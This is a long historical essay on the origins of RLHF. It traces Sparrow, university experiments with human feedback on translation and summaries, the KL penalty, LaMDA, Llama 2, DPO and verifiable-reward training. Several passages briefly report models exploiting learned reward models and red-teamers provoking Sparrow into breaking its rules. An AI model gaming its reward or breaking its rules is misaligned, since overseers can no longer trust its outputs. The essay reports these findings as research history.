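Glaese's team asked judges either to look for breaches of specific rules or to say only whether a conversation was harmful. Judges agreed with one another more when they looked for specific breaches, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.37 on a standard scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model given the rules also detected breaches better than a general harm detector trained on the same conversations.

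When a user writes something, Sparrow drafts eight replies. It writes four directly. For the other four it makes up two search queries, takes two results from each and writes one reply for each result. It then shows the user the reply with the highest combined score:

score = sigmoid(r − r̄) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the reply's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score, and p₁ to pₙ are the estimated chances that the reply follows each of the n rules. As an illustration, suppose a reply scores one point above average and has a 99% chance of following each of 23 rules. Its combined score is 0.73 × 0.99, or 0.72. If its chance of following one of the rules drops to 10%, the score falls only to 0.66. A reply with an average preference score that is almost certain to follow every rule gets 0.50, so the better-liked reply would still rank higher despite probably breaking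 a rule. Because the formula averages over all the rules, one likely breach counts for less as the list gets longer.

Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to generate good replies. The reward was the preference score plus the average rule score, adjusted to a similar scale, minus penalties for length and bad formatting. The team again used an actor-critic algorithm with a KL penalty. To save memory, they trained only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and shared the rest among the models that had to run at once.

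The training conversations came partly from self-play, in which Sparrow wrote the user's messages as well as its own replies and search queries. Each acceptable message became part of a longer conversation that Sparrow could train on later. The team started some conversations with questions from a public dataset or messages from human testers, and others with questions that a language model generated to provoke bad behaviour.

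When Sparrow gave evidence with a reply, judges found the reply plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training on preferences alone made people like the replies much more but also increased rule-breaking, which the rule model and the provocative questions then reduced. The researchers checked a small set of ordinary factual conversations themselves and judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

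However, the training did not make Sparrow more resistant to attempts to draw out stereotypes, insults, medical advice or legal advice, perhaps because the team had collected less data on the rules against these to spare its workers. Reinforcement learning also made some biases worse. On one set of ambiguous questions about people from different social groups, a measure of stereotyped answers rose from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means every answer fits the stereotype.

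### Where Sparrow's parts came from

The Sparrow paper states the source of most components, with wording that ranges from "borrow" and "following" to "similar to".

| Part of Sparrow | Main sources |
|---|---|
| Language model and sample conversation | DeepMind's work on Chinchilla and Gopher |
| Preference reward model | OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers; GopherCite |
| Repeated rounds of judgements and training | OpenAI's 2020 paper; InstructGPT is similar |
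| Goals of being helpful, correct and harmless | Anthropic, with "correct" in place of "honest" |
| Reinforcement learning for conversation | GopherCite's training scheme; Anthropic's 2022 assistant is similar |
| Actor-critic algorithm | DeepMind |
| Reranking | GopherCite, Anthropic's 2021 paper and Google's LaMDA |
| Written rules | DeepMind's survey of harms and other research; LaMDA's safety objectives are similar |
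| One model for all the rules | Research by Google and others on training models with written instructions |
| Replies with evidence | GopherCite and other DeepMind work on web search |
| Provocative questions from a language model | An earlier DeepMind paper, with Irving as last author |
| Self-play in conversation | The Sparrow team |

DeepMind supplied more of these parts than any other company, but counting them understates OpenAI's share. Glaese and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on language for both the preference model and the repeated rounds of judgements, which are central to RLHF. Some of the parts that Sparrow took from GopherCite also go back to OpenAI, because GopherCite followed OpenAI's papers.

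Sparrow's long reference list omits the 2017 paper, although GopherCite's team had said that its training set-up mirrored the one in that paper. Anyone who traced the method's history only through Sparrow's citations would miss DeepMind's part in the original method and give OpenAI too much credit.

Anthropic's role is easier to see, because Sparrow's designers treated Anthropic's assistant of April 2022 as the closest comparison for their reinforcement learning. They listed self-play, search, specific rules and machine-written adversarial prompts as their extensions of it. They also knew that LaMDA's designers had asked people about individual rules, but unlike LaMDA's designers, they used the separate judgements on each rule in training.

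DeepMind depended on OpenAI for very few artefacts. Sparrow's language model came from DeepMind, and so did the comparisons that trained its preference model.

Irving is also the only one of Sparrow's 34 authors who had signed any of OpenAI's main papers on human feedback, or the papers on GPT-3 and WebGPT. Others may have worked at OpenAI without signing those papers, so this count is a minimum. By contrast, eight people who signed Anthropic's first paper on assistants had co-written the GPT-3 paper.

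The paper's contributions statement suggests that Irving's role was mostly supervisory. He was one of three supervisors, and he also worked on the search system, the collection of human judgements, the evaluations and the writing. The paper doesn't list him among the people who built the reward models or worked on the reinforcement learning. Nat McAleese and Amelia Glaese led the training scheme. Firoiu, who had commented on DeepMind's 2018 plan, worked on the preference model, the supervised stage and the reinforcement learning. Eight of GopherCite's 11 authors, including Irving, later co-wrote the Sparrow paper, so most of the team's practical experience with language probably came from GopherCite.

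### DeepMind without Irving

No document shows what DeepMind would have done if Irving had stayed at OpenAI, so the following is inference. DeepMind would still have had the 2017 algorithm, people who had used it with human judges, and the 2018 plan, which already included language in reward modelling. It could still have read OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers, including the detailed account of how to train and check labellers. It had the engineers and computing power to copy the method, and the GopherCite results suggest that even reranking with a reward model, the easier part of the method, would have brought most of the benefit.

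Without Irving, DeepMind might have lacked someone senior who wanted to study human feedback mainly in language models. Its own experiments of 2018 were in games, and Jan Leike, who had led the writing of its plan, left for OpenAI in early 2021. Irving had wanted to work on language since 2017, and he could steer a team towards it. GopherCite would probably have come later or taken a different form without him, since its emphasis on quotations owed a good deal to his interest in debate. The delay would probably not have been long. DeepMind would have learned from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT in January 2022 that customers liked models trained to follow instructions, and its Interactive Agents team had a complete version of the method working by November. A reasonable guess is that DeepMind would have had an assistant trained on human comparisons some time in 2023, instead of September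 2022.

The estimate is much less certain if OpenAI's language research is removed as well as Irving. DeepMind would then have had to work out for itself how to keep a language model from exploiting its reward model, for which it could have drawn on Jaques's KL penalty, and how to get reliable judgements of text from contractors, for which it could have drawn on Kreutzer's translation experiments. Leike might also have stayed in London to pursue his plan, since the team he left to lead at OpenAI might not have existed. DeepMind would probably still have reached a language assistant by this route, perhaps a year or two later, starting from a method that its safety researchers had developed jointly with OpenAI's.

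## Human feedback on text by groups without OpenAI staff, 2017 to 2022

Anthropic and DeepMind both had people who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI or alongside its researchers, so their work can't show whether anyone would have arrived at the same method independently. University groups in Maryland, Heidelberg, Darmstadt and Massachusetts are a better test, as are the teams at Google and Meta that built the assistants LaMDA and BlenderBot 3. None of the university papers has an OpenAI employee among its authors. Title pages don't give authors' earlier employers, but OpenAI was only 19 months old when the first of the translation papers below appeared, so it had few former employees.

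The translation and summarization teams wanted human judgements mainly to save money. Translation programs normally learn from human translations, and summarizers from human-written summaries. Both are expensive to produce, while a reader can rate or compare finished texts quickly. These teams did not present their work as a way to make advanced AI safer.

### Ratings of translations

Before 2017, researchers had already trained translation programs by reinforcement learning, with an automatic score called BLEU as the reward. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with one by a human translator, so it can't be used where no human translation exists. A user's rating could replace BLEU, but the program would learn only how good its attempt was, not what a better one would look like. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine,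 because a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays.

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested whether such ratings were good enough to learn from. Their paper came out the month after the OpenAI–DeepMind one. For training, they used BLEU scores instead of collecting human ratings, and distorted the scores to resemble human ones by rounding them to a few levels, making them harsher or kinder, and adding random noise. To choose a realistic amount of noise, they studied 7,200 translations that several online workers had rated. A translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from a single worker.

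The program first learned from nearly 190,000 translated sentences from TED talks. It then translated about 165,000 sentences, received one score for each, and adjusted itself with advantage actor-critic, the algorithm that Christiano's team used for Atari games. Both teams took the algorithm from a 2016 paper by Volodymyr Mnih and others. With undistorted scores, one pass raised the average score of the German-to-English translations from 38.3 to 41.1, and of the Chinese-to-English ones from 32.8 to 33.9. Realistic noise cut the gains by about 30%. More than 95% of the scored sentences had also appeared in the earlier training, so the gains mostly show improvement on familiar sentences. On new sentences, BLEU rose by 1.8 points for German and 0.9 for Chinese.

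The program trained directly on the scores, without a reward model. With real human feedback, a person would therefore have had to judge every translation it tried.

Nguyen and colleagues had first adapted an older actor-critic method for translation, but it worked badly without reference translations. Ryan Lowe, who later led OpenAI's InstructGPT team, helped devise that method. So OpenAI was also hiring people who had learned elsewhere how to apply reinforcement learning to text.

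Julia Kreutzer's group at Heidelberg University moved from simulated to real feedback the following year. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay customers had given to Spanish translations of product titles. Training on these ratings did not improve the translation program, and it did exactly as well when the team shuffled the ratings at random among the translations. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their ratings did not correlate with the customers'. Customers may have been rating the product, the photograph or the purchase rather than the translation.

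In one experiment the team also trained a network to predict the star ratings and used its predictions as part of the reward. The predicted rating went up, but BLEU hardly moved and the translations needed more correction than before, because the network greatly overrated translations with serious faults. OpenAI's researchers saw the same failure when their models exploited a reward model, and the Heidelberg team found it without citing the 2017 paper.

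Customers' clicks were more useful. A Spanish shopper looking for a bicycle lock might type "candado". eBay's software would translate the query, find English titles and translate those back, perhaps using the word "cerradura". If the shopper clicked on a title, the team rewarded the program for each word of its translation that matched the original query. The share of matching words rose from 46% to 68%. However, imitating the translations already in eBay's records raised it to 63% and produced nearly all of the improvement in BLEU, so the reward added only a little.

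### The Heidelberg experiment with a learned reward

In May 2018, the group published what is probably the earliest close match to OpenAI's later work on language. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, blamed the eBay result on unreliable ratings and set out to collect better ones. They recruited university students fluent in German and English. Sixteen rated 800 translated sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale, and 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs.

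Comparisons were no more reliable than ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the students agreed with one another at 0.24 when comparing and 0.23 when rating. The team could also correct the ratings for each student's habits:

adjusted rating = (rating − the student's average) / the student's standard deviation

A 3 is praise from a strict student whose average rating is 2, but criticism from a generous student whose average is 4. Adjusting for such differences raised agreement on ratings to 0.28. Comparisons can't be corrected this way, and they can't show whether two equally good translations are both excellent or both terrible.

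The team then trained two reward models, one to predict the adjusted ratings and one to predict the comparisons. For the second they used the Bradley–Terry formula, "following" the 2017 paper. They trained a translation program on new sentences, using a reward model to score five attempts at each. The original program had a BLEU score of 27.0. Training with the comparison-based reward model raised it to 27.8, and with the rating-based one to 28.1. Training directly on the 800 rated translations, without a reward model, raised it only to 27.5. This was good evidence that a small number of human judgements improves a program more when used to train a reward model than when used directly, and it came 16 months before OpenAI's first paper on language.

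One weakness of the experiment is that about four-fifths of the reward models' training used translations scored automatically by BLEU rather than by people. The researchers added 90,000 of these because 800 human ratings were too few to train a network. The finding that ratings beat comparisons is also uncertain, because the comparison-based model had half as many training examples.

Kreutzer and colleagues knew that a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. To keep the translation program away from such text, they made its sampling favour translations to which it already assigned high probability. OpenAI later used the KL penalty for the same purpose.

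OpenAI settled on comparisons the next year. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) objects that the 2017 paper and OpenAI's two papers on language had promoted comparisons without evaluating their reliability. This objection is only partly fair. Both language papers reported how often labellers agreed with researchers, but neither included a side-by-side test of ratings and comparisons like the one in Heidelberg.

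### Summaries in Darmstadt

At the Technical University of Darmstadt, human feedback on text grew out of older research on robots and games. In *APRIL*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (August 2018) described a program that learns to summarize news by asking a user which of two summaries is better. (The Paris group had used the same name for a robot-learning method in 2012.) They thanked Johannes Fürnkranz and Christian Wirth, who had worked on preference-based reinforcement learning at the same university. They tested two learning algorithms and chose one of them partly because Wirth's 2016 method had used it. They mentioned the OpenAI–DeepMind paper once, as an example of the approach applied to Atari games.

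An earlier method for learning from such comparisons needed hundreds of thousands of them, even when a simulated user never made a mistake. It used each answer for a single adjustment and then discarded it. Gao and colleagues split the problem in two. Their program first used the answers to rank possible summaries, again with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then practised building summaries against the ranking. The reward was:

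r(y) = the share of all possible summaries that y would beat

The Darmstadt method gives a summary a reward of 0.9 if it would beat 90% of the alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic used the reward model's raw score instead, so this part of the method had a different origin.

With ten comparisons, the new program did about as well as, or better than, the old method did with 100. Seven readers compared the two programs' summaries on three topics, and all seven preferred the new program's summary on every topic. But the comparisons used to produce those summaries came from simulated users. The new program made its summaries only by selecting sentences from the articles, learned from scratch for each new set of articles, and ran on a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory.

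In June 2019 the same three researchers, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, replaced the simple learning algorithm with a neural network in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*. They also tested the method with real users, who could easily give reliable comparisons and got better results than with the earlier method.

Three months later the group joined researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel to train a reward model that would work for any article. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) first compared ROUGE, the usual automatic score for summaries, with crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. ROUGE counts the phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The workers considered fewer than half of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE to be good, so a program trained to raise its ROUGE score was often learning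 the wrong thing.

Their reward model read an article and a summary and returned a score. It represented the text using BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The researchers tried training the reward model to predict the ratings directly, and also tried training it on comparisons derived from the ratings. Five rated summaries per article give ten pairs, so 500 articles give 5,000 pairs, minus any ties. Learning from the pairs worked slightly better, the opposite of the result in Heidelberg. The researchers' explanation was that learning from pairs pushes the model to put summaries in the right order, which is what matters when a program is searching for the best one.

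They then used the reward model to train two existing summarizers by reinforcement learning. The first picked sentences from the article, and five readers rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two leading systems. The second also rewrote the sentences it picked. On 20 articles, three readers preferred the version trained on the learned reward 75% of the time and the version trained on ROUGE 15% of the time, although the ROUGE-trained version had higher ROUGE scores.

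These tests were small, and the training was also limited. Reinforcement learning changed only how the second summarizer chose its sentences, while the part that rewrote them stayed fixed. The researchers also gave the first summarizer a bonus for picking any of an article's first three sentences, and cut off the second when its summary became 20% longer than the human-written one. OpenAI's paper of the same month used 60,000 comparisons for its main summarizers and trained a whole language model. But Böhm and colleagues had trained a reward model on human judgements and used it to train a summarizer, and they suggested translation, text simplification and dialogue as the next uses. In 2020, Stiennon's team at OpenAI named the Böhm paper as one of two whose approach it followed.

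### Where the KL penalty came from

The KL penalty, which the Heidelberg and Darmstadt systems lacked, came from a project on music. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that had learned to write melodies by predicting the next note, but whose tunes wandered and often repeated the same note. Natasha Jaques, who worked at MIT and Google Brain, and her co-authors tried to improve it by rewarding it for following rules of music theory. They added the penalty because they didn't fully trust the rules to capture what makes music beautiful, and they didn't want the network to forget what it had learned from real tunes.

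Their solution was to keep a frozen copy of the original network and penalize the new one for departing from it. At each step the network earns:

r/c + log p − log π

Here r is the reward from the rules, p and π are the probabilities that the frozen copy and the new network give to the chosen note, and c sets the balance between the rules and the frozen copy. The log p term favours notes that would be plausible in real music. The −log π term favours variety, since it is zero for a network that always plays the same note. Multiplying the expression by c gives r − c·log(π/p), which is the reward OpenAI later used for language models, with β in place of c.

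For a single choice, the best policy under this reward has a simple form:

π is proportional to p × exp(r/c)

Suppose, for illustration, that the original network plays note A 80% of the time and note B 20%, and the rules give B a reward of 1 and A nothing. The new network should then play B 65% of the time if c is 0.5, 40% if c is 1, and 29% if c is 2, so the rules adjust the original probabilities without replacing them. In a listening test, people found the resulting melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's. The team also used the method to generate chemical formulas for drug-like molecules, and more of the results were valid.

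Jaques and colleagues took the mathematics from KL control, a branch of control theory, and credited work by Emanuel Todorov, Bert Kappen and Konrad Rawlik. One existing method penalized an agent for departing from its own previous version, and another for departing from purely random behaviour. Jaques and colleagues introduced a penalty for departing from a fixed network already trained on real examples, which RLHF also uses.

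The melody network was trained without human judgements, but Jaques soon applied the idea to conversation. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, by Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, appeared in July 2019, two months before OpenAI's first paper on language. It described a website where people had chatted with more than 40 dialogue models over several months. The MIT team trained new models on these conversations. They argued that asking people to press a button whenever they liked a reply "does not scale", and instead looked for signs of approval in the conversations, such as cheerful language, long messages and a willingness to keep talking.

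The KL penalty also addressed a problem with training only on old conversations. Models that cannot try out new replies during training tend to overestimate the value of replies their data covers poorly, because they get no feedback to correct the estimates. The penalty kept the models to replies that were likely under a model trained on ordinary conversation. When people chatted with the finished models, they did significantly better than models trained by earlier methods for learning from fixed records.

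The eBay experiment, where clicks had worked and star ratings had not, partly supports the preference for indirect signals. But OpenAI and Anthropic later bought tens of thousands of explicit judgements and trained assistants on them, so the objection about scale did not hold for companies that could afford labellers. The MIT team used a KL penalty but designed its reward formulas by hand instead of training a reward model on people's judgements. Darmstadt did train a reward model, but without a KL penalty.

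This history explains why Menick and colleagues, in DeepMind's GopherCite paper, cited both of Jaques's papers, a 2018 paper by Simon Schmitt and others, and OpenAI's 2019 paper for the KL penalty. The citation is fair, because the OpenAI team had taken the penalty from Jaques. DeepMind probably got it through OpenAI, since Menick and colleagues copied their reinforcement learning set-up from an earlier DeepMind paper by Ethan Perez and others. That paper's last author, Geoffrey Irving, had also co-written OpenAI's 2019 paper. But DeepMind could have taken the penalty directly from Jaques, so on this point it needed OpenAI less than its staff records suggest.

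### LaMDA, BlenderBot 3 and instruction tuning

Unlike the universities, Google and Meta had very large language models and the money to pay for human judgements. Google described its assistant LaMDA in January 2022. People held conversations with it and rated its replies one at a time, and Google trained classifiers to predict the ratings. LaMDA wrote several replies to each message, and the classifiers' scores determined which one the user saw. It also learned from human demonstrations how to query a search engine, and according to Menick and colleagues it could search several times before answering a question. It supported its claims with a web address, so users had to find the relevant passage themselves.

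LaMDA had a learned predictor of human judgement, as RLHF does, but used it for reranking. Glaese and colleagues, who designed DeepMind's Sparrow, described LaMDA's training as supervised learning and ranking rather than reinforcement learning. The difference matters less for quality, since reranking also brought most of GopherCite's improvement, than as evidence of whether LaMDA's method came from OpenAI. If Google's team had been copying OpenAI's two papers on summaries, it would probably have asked people to compare replies and then trained the model with PPO. It did neither, although both papers had been public for more than a year.

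Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and let the public chat with it online. Users could rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Meta planned to use this feedback to improve later versions. BlenderBot 3 wrote its own search queries, as LaMDA did, and Glaese and colleagues noted that neither system used reinforcement learning. Meta built the largest BlenderBot 3 on OPT, a language model it had trained to match GPT-3, and in that respect relied on OpenAI's work on scale rather than its safety research.

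LaMDA's paper has dozens of authors, and ruling out a former OpenAI employee among them would require checking each person's career history. The design of the two assistants is stronger evidence of independence from OpenAI than the author lists are, because someone who had learned OpenAI's method there would probably have used it.

Two other projects from 2021, Google's FLAN and an open research collaboration's T0, taught language models to follow instructions without any judgements of their outputs. Their developers took existing collections of questions with known answers and rewrote them as instructions. For example, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative becomes a series of requests to say whether the reviewer liked the film. A model trained on many such collections can then follow instructions for kinds of task it hasn't seen. These projects show that other groups were working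 towards models that do what users ask, and had found a cheaper way to get part of the way there. They are not evidence that anyone else would have invented RLHF, because they used supervised fine-tuning with no reward model.

### Did anyone else have the whole recipe?

The five university projects below all trained a text-writing program on feedback, using reinforcement learning or a closely related method. They differ in where the judgements came from, whether a learned model replaced the judges, and whether and how the researchers used the 2017 paper.

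| Project | Source of judgements | Learned reward | 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, translated talks, July 2017 | Simulated ratings | No | Not cited |
| Heidelberg and eBay, product titles, April 2018 | Customers' stars and clicks | In one experiment | Not cited |
| Heidelberg, translated talks, May 2018 | Students' ratings and comparisons | Yes | Source of the comparison formula |
| Darmstadt, news summaries, August 2018 | Simulated comparisons | Yes | Cited as an example |
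| Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan, news summaries, September 2019 | Crowd workers' ratings | Yes | Not cited |

The Heidelberg team combined human judgements, a reward model and reinforcement learning on text in May 2018, and the Darmstadt team did so by September 2019, so groups connected to OpenAI were not the only ones to do this. Neither team clearly discovered the method independently. Kreutzer and colleagues, the Heidelberg team, took their formula for comparisons from the 2017 paper and cited it as earlier work on learning a reward from people. But their better results came from ratings, which didn't require the formula, so without the 2017 paper they would have lost only the weaker half of their experiment.

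The missing citation of the 2017 OpenAI–DeepMind paper in the Darmstadt paper of 2019 is less significant than it looks, because three of the six Darmstadt authors had cited it the year before. However, their method has a well-documented source in Darmstadt's own research on preferences, which goes back to 2011, and they took the Bradley–Terry formula from the statisticians who devised it. They would quite likely have reached the same result without the 2017 paper.

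Both teams worked on a very small scale. The Heidelberg reward model learned from 800 human-rated translations and the Darmstadt one from 2,500 summaries, while InstructGPT's used rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Each system did a single task, and neither started from a large general language model, so more feedback could not have turned either into an assistant. The pattern therefore mostly holds, since the groups with the weakest ties to OpenAI either used the full method on small, specialized systems or built large assistants without reinforcement learning.

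The two halves might have been brought together without OpenAI's work. Three years is a short time, and university teams could not have afforded to train a model like GPT-3, however much they knew about feedback. In 2019, a company could have found a published example of a reward model for text in the Darmstadt paper, and the KL penalty in Jaques's 2016 work.

Google is the most informative case because it had nearly everything it needed in house. Jaques had worked on the KL penalty at Google Brain, and by January 2022 the company had a large language model, people rating its conversations and classifiers that predicted the ratings. It could also read OpenAI's detailed 2020 paper on summaries. Google still released LaMDA's results without the last stage, reinforcement learning. Its researchers almost certainly knew about the method, so they probably saw too little reason to prefer it to reranking,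 which was simpler and already worked.

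## Adoption after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed developers that a model trained with RLHF could be a successful product. A company's adoption of the method in 2023 is therefore very weak evidence that anyone would have found it without OpenAI. Later projects are more useful for showing which parts of OpenAI's recipe other groups kept and which they soon found they could replace.

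### Llama 2

Meta's BlenderBot 3, released in August 2022, used no reinforcement learning, although the InstructGPT paper had been public for five months. Within a year, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) described in *Llama 2* Meta chat models trained with all three stages of the InstructGPT recipe. They wrote that no publicly released model could yet replace ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Claude, and noted that the companies had fine-tuned those products heavily on human preferences. Meta also had a new base model by then, so ChatGPT may not have been the only reason for the change.

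Meta's Llama 2 team took its basic reward-model loss from InstructGPT and its PPO scheme from OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries. It took from Anthropic's work the finding that helpfulness and safety can conflict, and it trained a separate reward model for each. Anthropic's context distillation technique inspired the team's method for getting a model to keep following an instruction through a long conversation. Like Anthropic, Meta collected new comparisons of its latest models' responses every week.

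Meta also used data from both companies, about 190,000 comparisons from OpenAI and 166,000 from Anthropic. It started training reward models on these and other public datasets while it waited for comparisons from its own workers, who eventually made 1,418,091. The team kept some of the public data in the final mixture because it did no harm and might make the reward models harder to exploit. Meta had enough comparisons of its own that it could probably have managed without OpenAI's, though it would have started more slowly.

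Some parts were Meta's own. Workers recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, and the team built this into the loss for the reward model:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin m is larger when the worker's preference was stronger. If the chosen answer scores one point more than the other, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1 (an illustrative value). The higher loss makes training push the two scores further apart.

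The team also relied on PPO less than OpenAI had. For most of the project it used rejection sampling alone, and it added PPO only after the fourth version of the model. Rejection sampling uses reranking for training: the model writes several answers, the reward model picks the best, and the model learns to imitate it. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, and the team fixed this by training later versions on good answers from all the earlier ones.

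Many of Touvron and colleagues' team had at first preferred supervised training and seen reinforcement learning as "a somewhat shadowy field", but they came to think it highly effective for its cost. A model trained by imitation copies people's poor answers and can't easily surpass the best writers, whereas people can judge answers that are better than any they could write themselves. The team suggested that RLHF was the fundamental reason language models could write better than human annotators.

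Meta's evidence doesn't go that far, because the team didn't compare RLHF with supervised training that cost the same. Meta's own reward models, which may have favoured Meta's models, rated the third version of Llama 2 above ChatGPT before the team had used PPO. In a later test without coding or reasoning questions, human judges preferred the largest finished model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and called 31.5% ties. The results support training on human comparisons more strongly than they support OpenAI's choice of PPO.

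The Llama 2 report also shows how credit had begun to go to OpenAI. It names OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarization as the first to showcase RLHF for language models, although OpenAI researchers had published results on text in 2019 and Kreutzer's group in Heidelberg had done so in 2018.

### TRL and models trained on ChatGPT's answers

Many smaller groups learned the method through TRL, a free software library that began in 2020 in Leandro von Werra's own repository. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, now maintains it. Von Werra, Belkada and colleagues (2020) wrote in *TRL* that the library's PPO code "largely follows the structure" of OpenAI's 2019 paper on style and summaries, and linked to both the paper and the paper's code.

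The early TRL library can fairly be called a partial reimplementation of OpenAI's 2019 code. According to an early guide, *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*, it worked only with GPT-2 and used a KL penalty. Its main example trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, a task much like OpenAI's 2019 work on cheerful stories. But the reward came from an existing program that recognised positive reviews, and the library, unlike OpenAI's code, could not train a reward model on human judgements. Von Werra built TRL on Hugging Face's software for language models. The acknowledgement is evidence that he followed OpenAI's design, but not that he copied its code line by line.

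Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for a later version covers InstructGPT's three stages in order. *TRL*, the overview of version 1, instead emphasizes supervised fine-tuning and two newer algorithms, one from Stanford and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Other groups skipped human feedback and trained on the answers of OpenAI's models. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people. They asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce more in the same style and collected 52,000 pairs for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest version of Meta's first LLaMA model on them took three hours and cost less than $100. The five student authors then compared the two models' answers in a blind test, in which Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

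Alpaca was trained on outputs from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, but did not itself undergo RLHF. It also reproduced the short answers typical of OpenAI's model. The team limited Alpaca to academic research partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models. In the acknowledgements, the team thanked OpenAI for "paving the path and showing what can be achieved", acknowledging that it had depended on OpenAI for information as well as data.

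Two weeks later, researchers at several universities released Vicuna, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 gave Vicuna's answers to 80 questions a total score of 638, compared with 693 for ChatGPT's. The team called this test "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was poor at judging coding and mathematics. Vicuna therefore depended on OpenAI's models for both its fine-tuning data and its evaluation.

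These projects depended on OpenAI more directly than any laboratory in the earlier sections did, but mostly on its finished products. Imitating those products didn't require an understanding of reward models, but it had limits. Touvron and colleagues judged that Alpaca and Vicuna still fell short of the commercial assistants. Lambert writes that many early papers tried to approximate RLHF and related methods by imitation, but later research repeatedly found those methods hard to do without.

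### Direct preference optimisation

A Stanford team made the first widely used change to the RLHF method itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train a model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The paper began by reviewing "the RLHF pipeline in Ziegler et al.", the 2019 OpenAI paper, and kept that pipeline's goal of raising the reward while limiting the KL divergence from the starting model.

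Their method, known as DPO, uses the mathematical solution to that problem. For a reward r, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π0 × exp(r/β), the same form that appeared in Jaques's work on melodies. Turned around, the formula gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r = β·log(π/π0) + β·log Z

Z is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1. It is far too expensive to calculate, since that would mean adding up every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

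P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β·log(π(A)/π0(A)) − β·log(π(B)/π0(B)))

At the start of training π equals π0, so the formula gives 50% for every pair. If training then doubles the probability of answer A and halves that of answer B, and β is 0.5 (again an illustrative value), the formula predicts that a person will choose A 67% of the time. Training adjusts the model directly so that these predictions match people's choices. The language model acts as its own reward model, and it doesn't have to write any new answers during training.

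The team tested DPO on the comparisons of summaries that OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The largest models tested had only about 6 billion parameters.

DPO replaced two of OpenAI's three stages, but it still built on earlier work. Rafailov and colleagues solved a problem that earlier researchers had set out, and they tested their solution with data from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their work is better evidence that researchers could replace PPO, the part of the method most closely tied to OpenAI, than that they could reach the same result without OpenAI's work.

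### Rewards from checkable answers

A larger change came when developers replaced the reward model with a program that checks answers. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes models that the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, built from Meta's Llama 3.1. The team trained them with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a method it called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that last stage, the model earned a reward only if it solved a mathematics problem or followed an instruction that software could check.

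The new stage still drew heavily on OpenAI's work. Lambert and colleagues used PPO and a KL penalty, and copied practical details from OpenAI's 2019 and 2022 papers, such as starting PPO's value network from a reward model. They described their objective as very similar to RLHF's, with a checking function in place of the learned reward. On school mathematics, adding a reward model's scores to the checking function's rewards gave worse results than using the checking function alone.

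In January 2025, DeepSeek went further by training a model called R1-Zero from a base model without supervised fine-tuning or human preferences (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The model earned rewards for correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team avoided reward models for reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs, a problem that OpenAI, DeepMind and Kreutzer's group had met earlier.

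DeepSeek also had its own algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which simplifies PPO by removing the value network. For each question the model writes a group of answers, in this case 16, and the algorithm compares each with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

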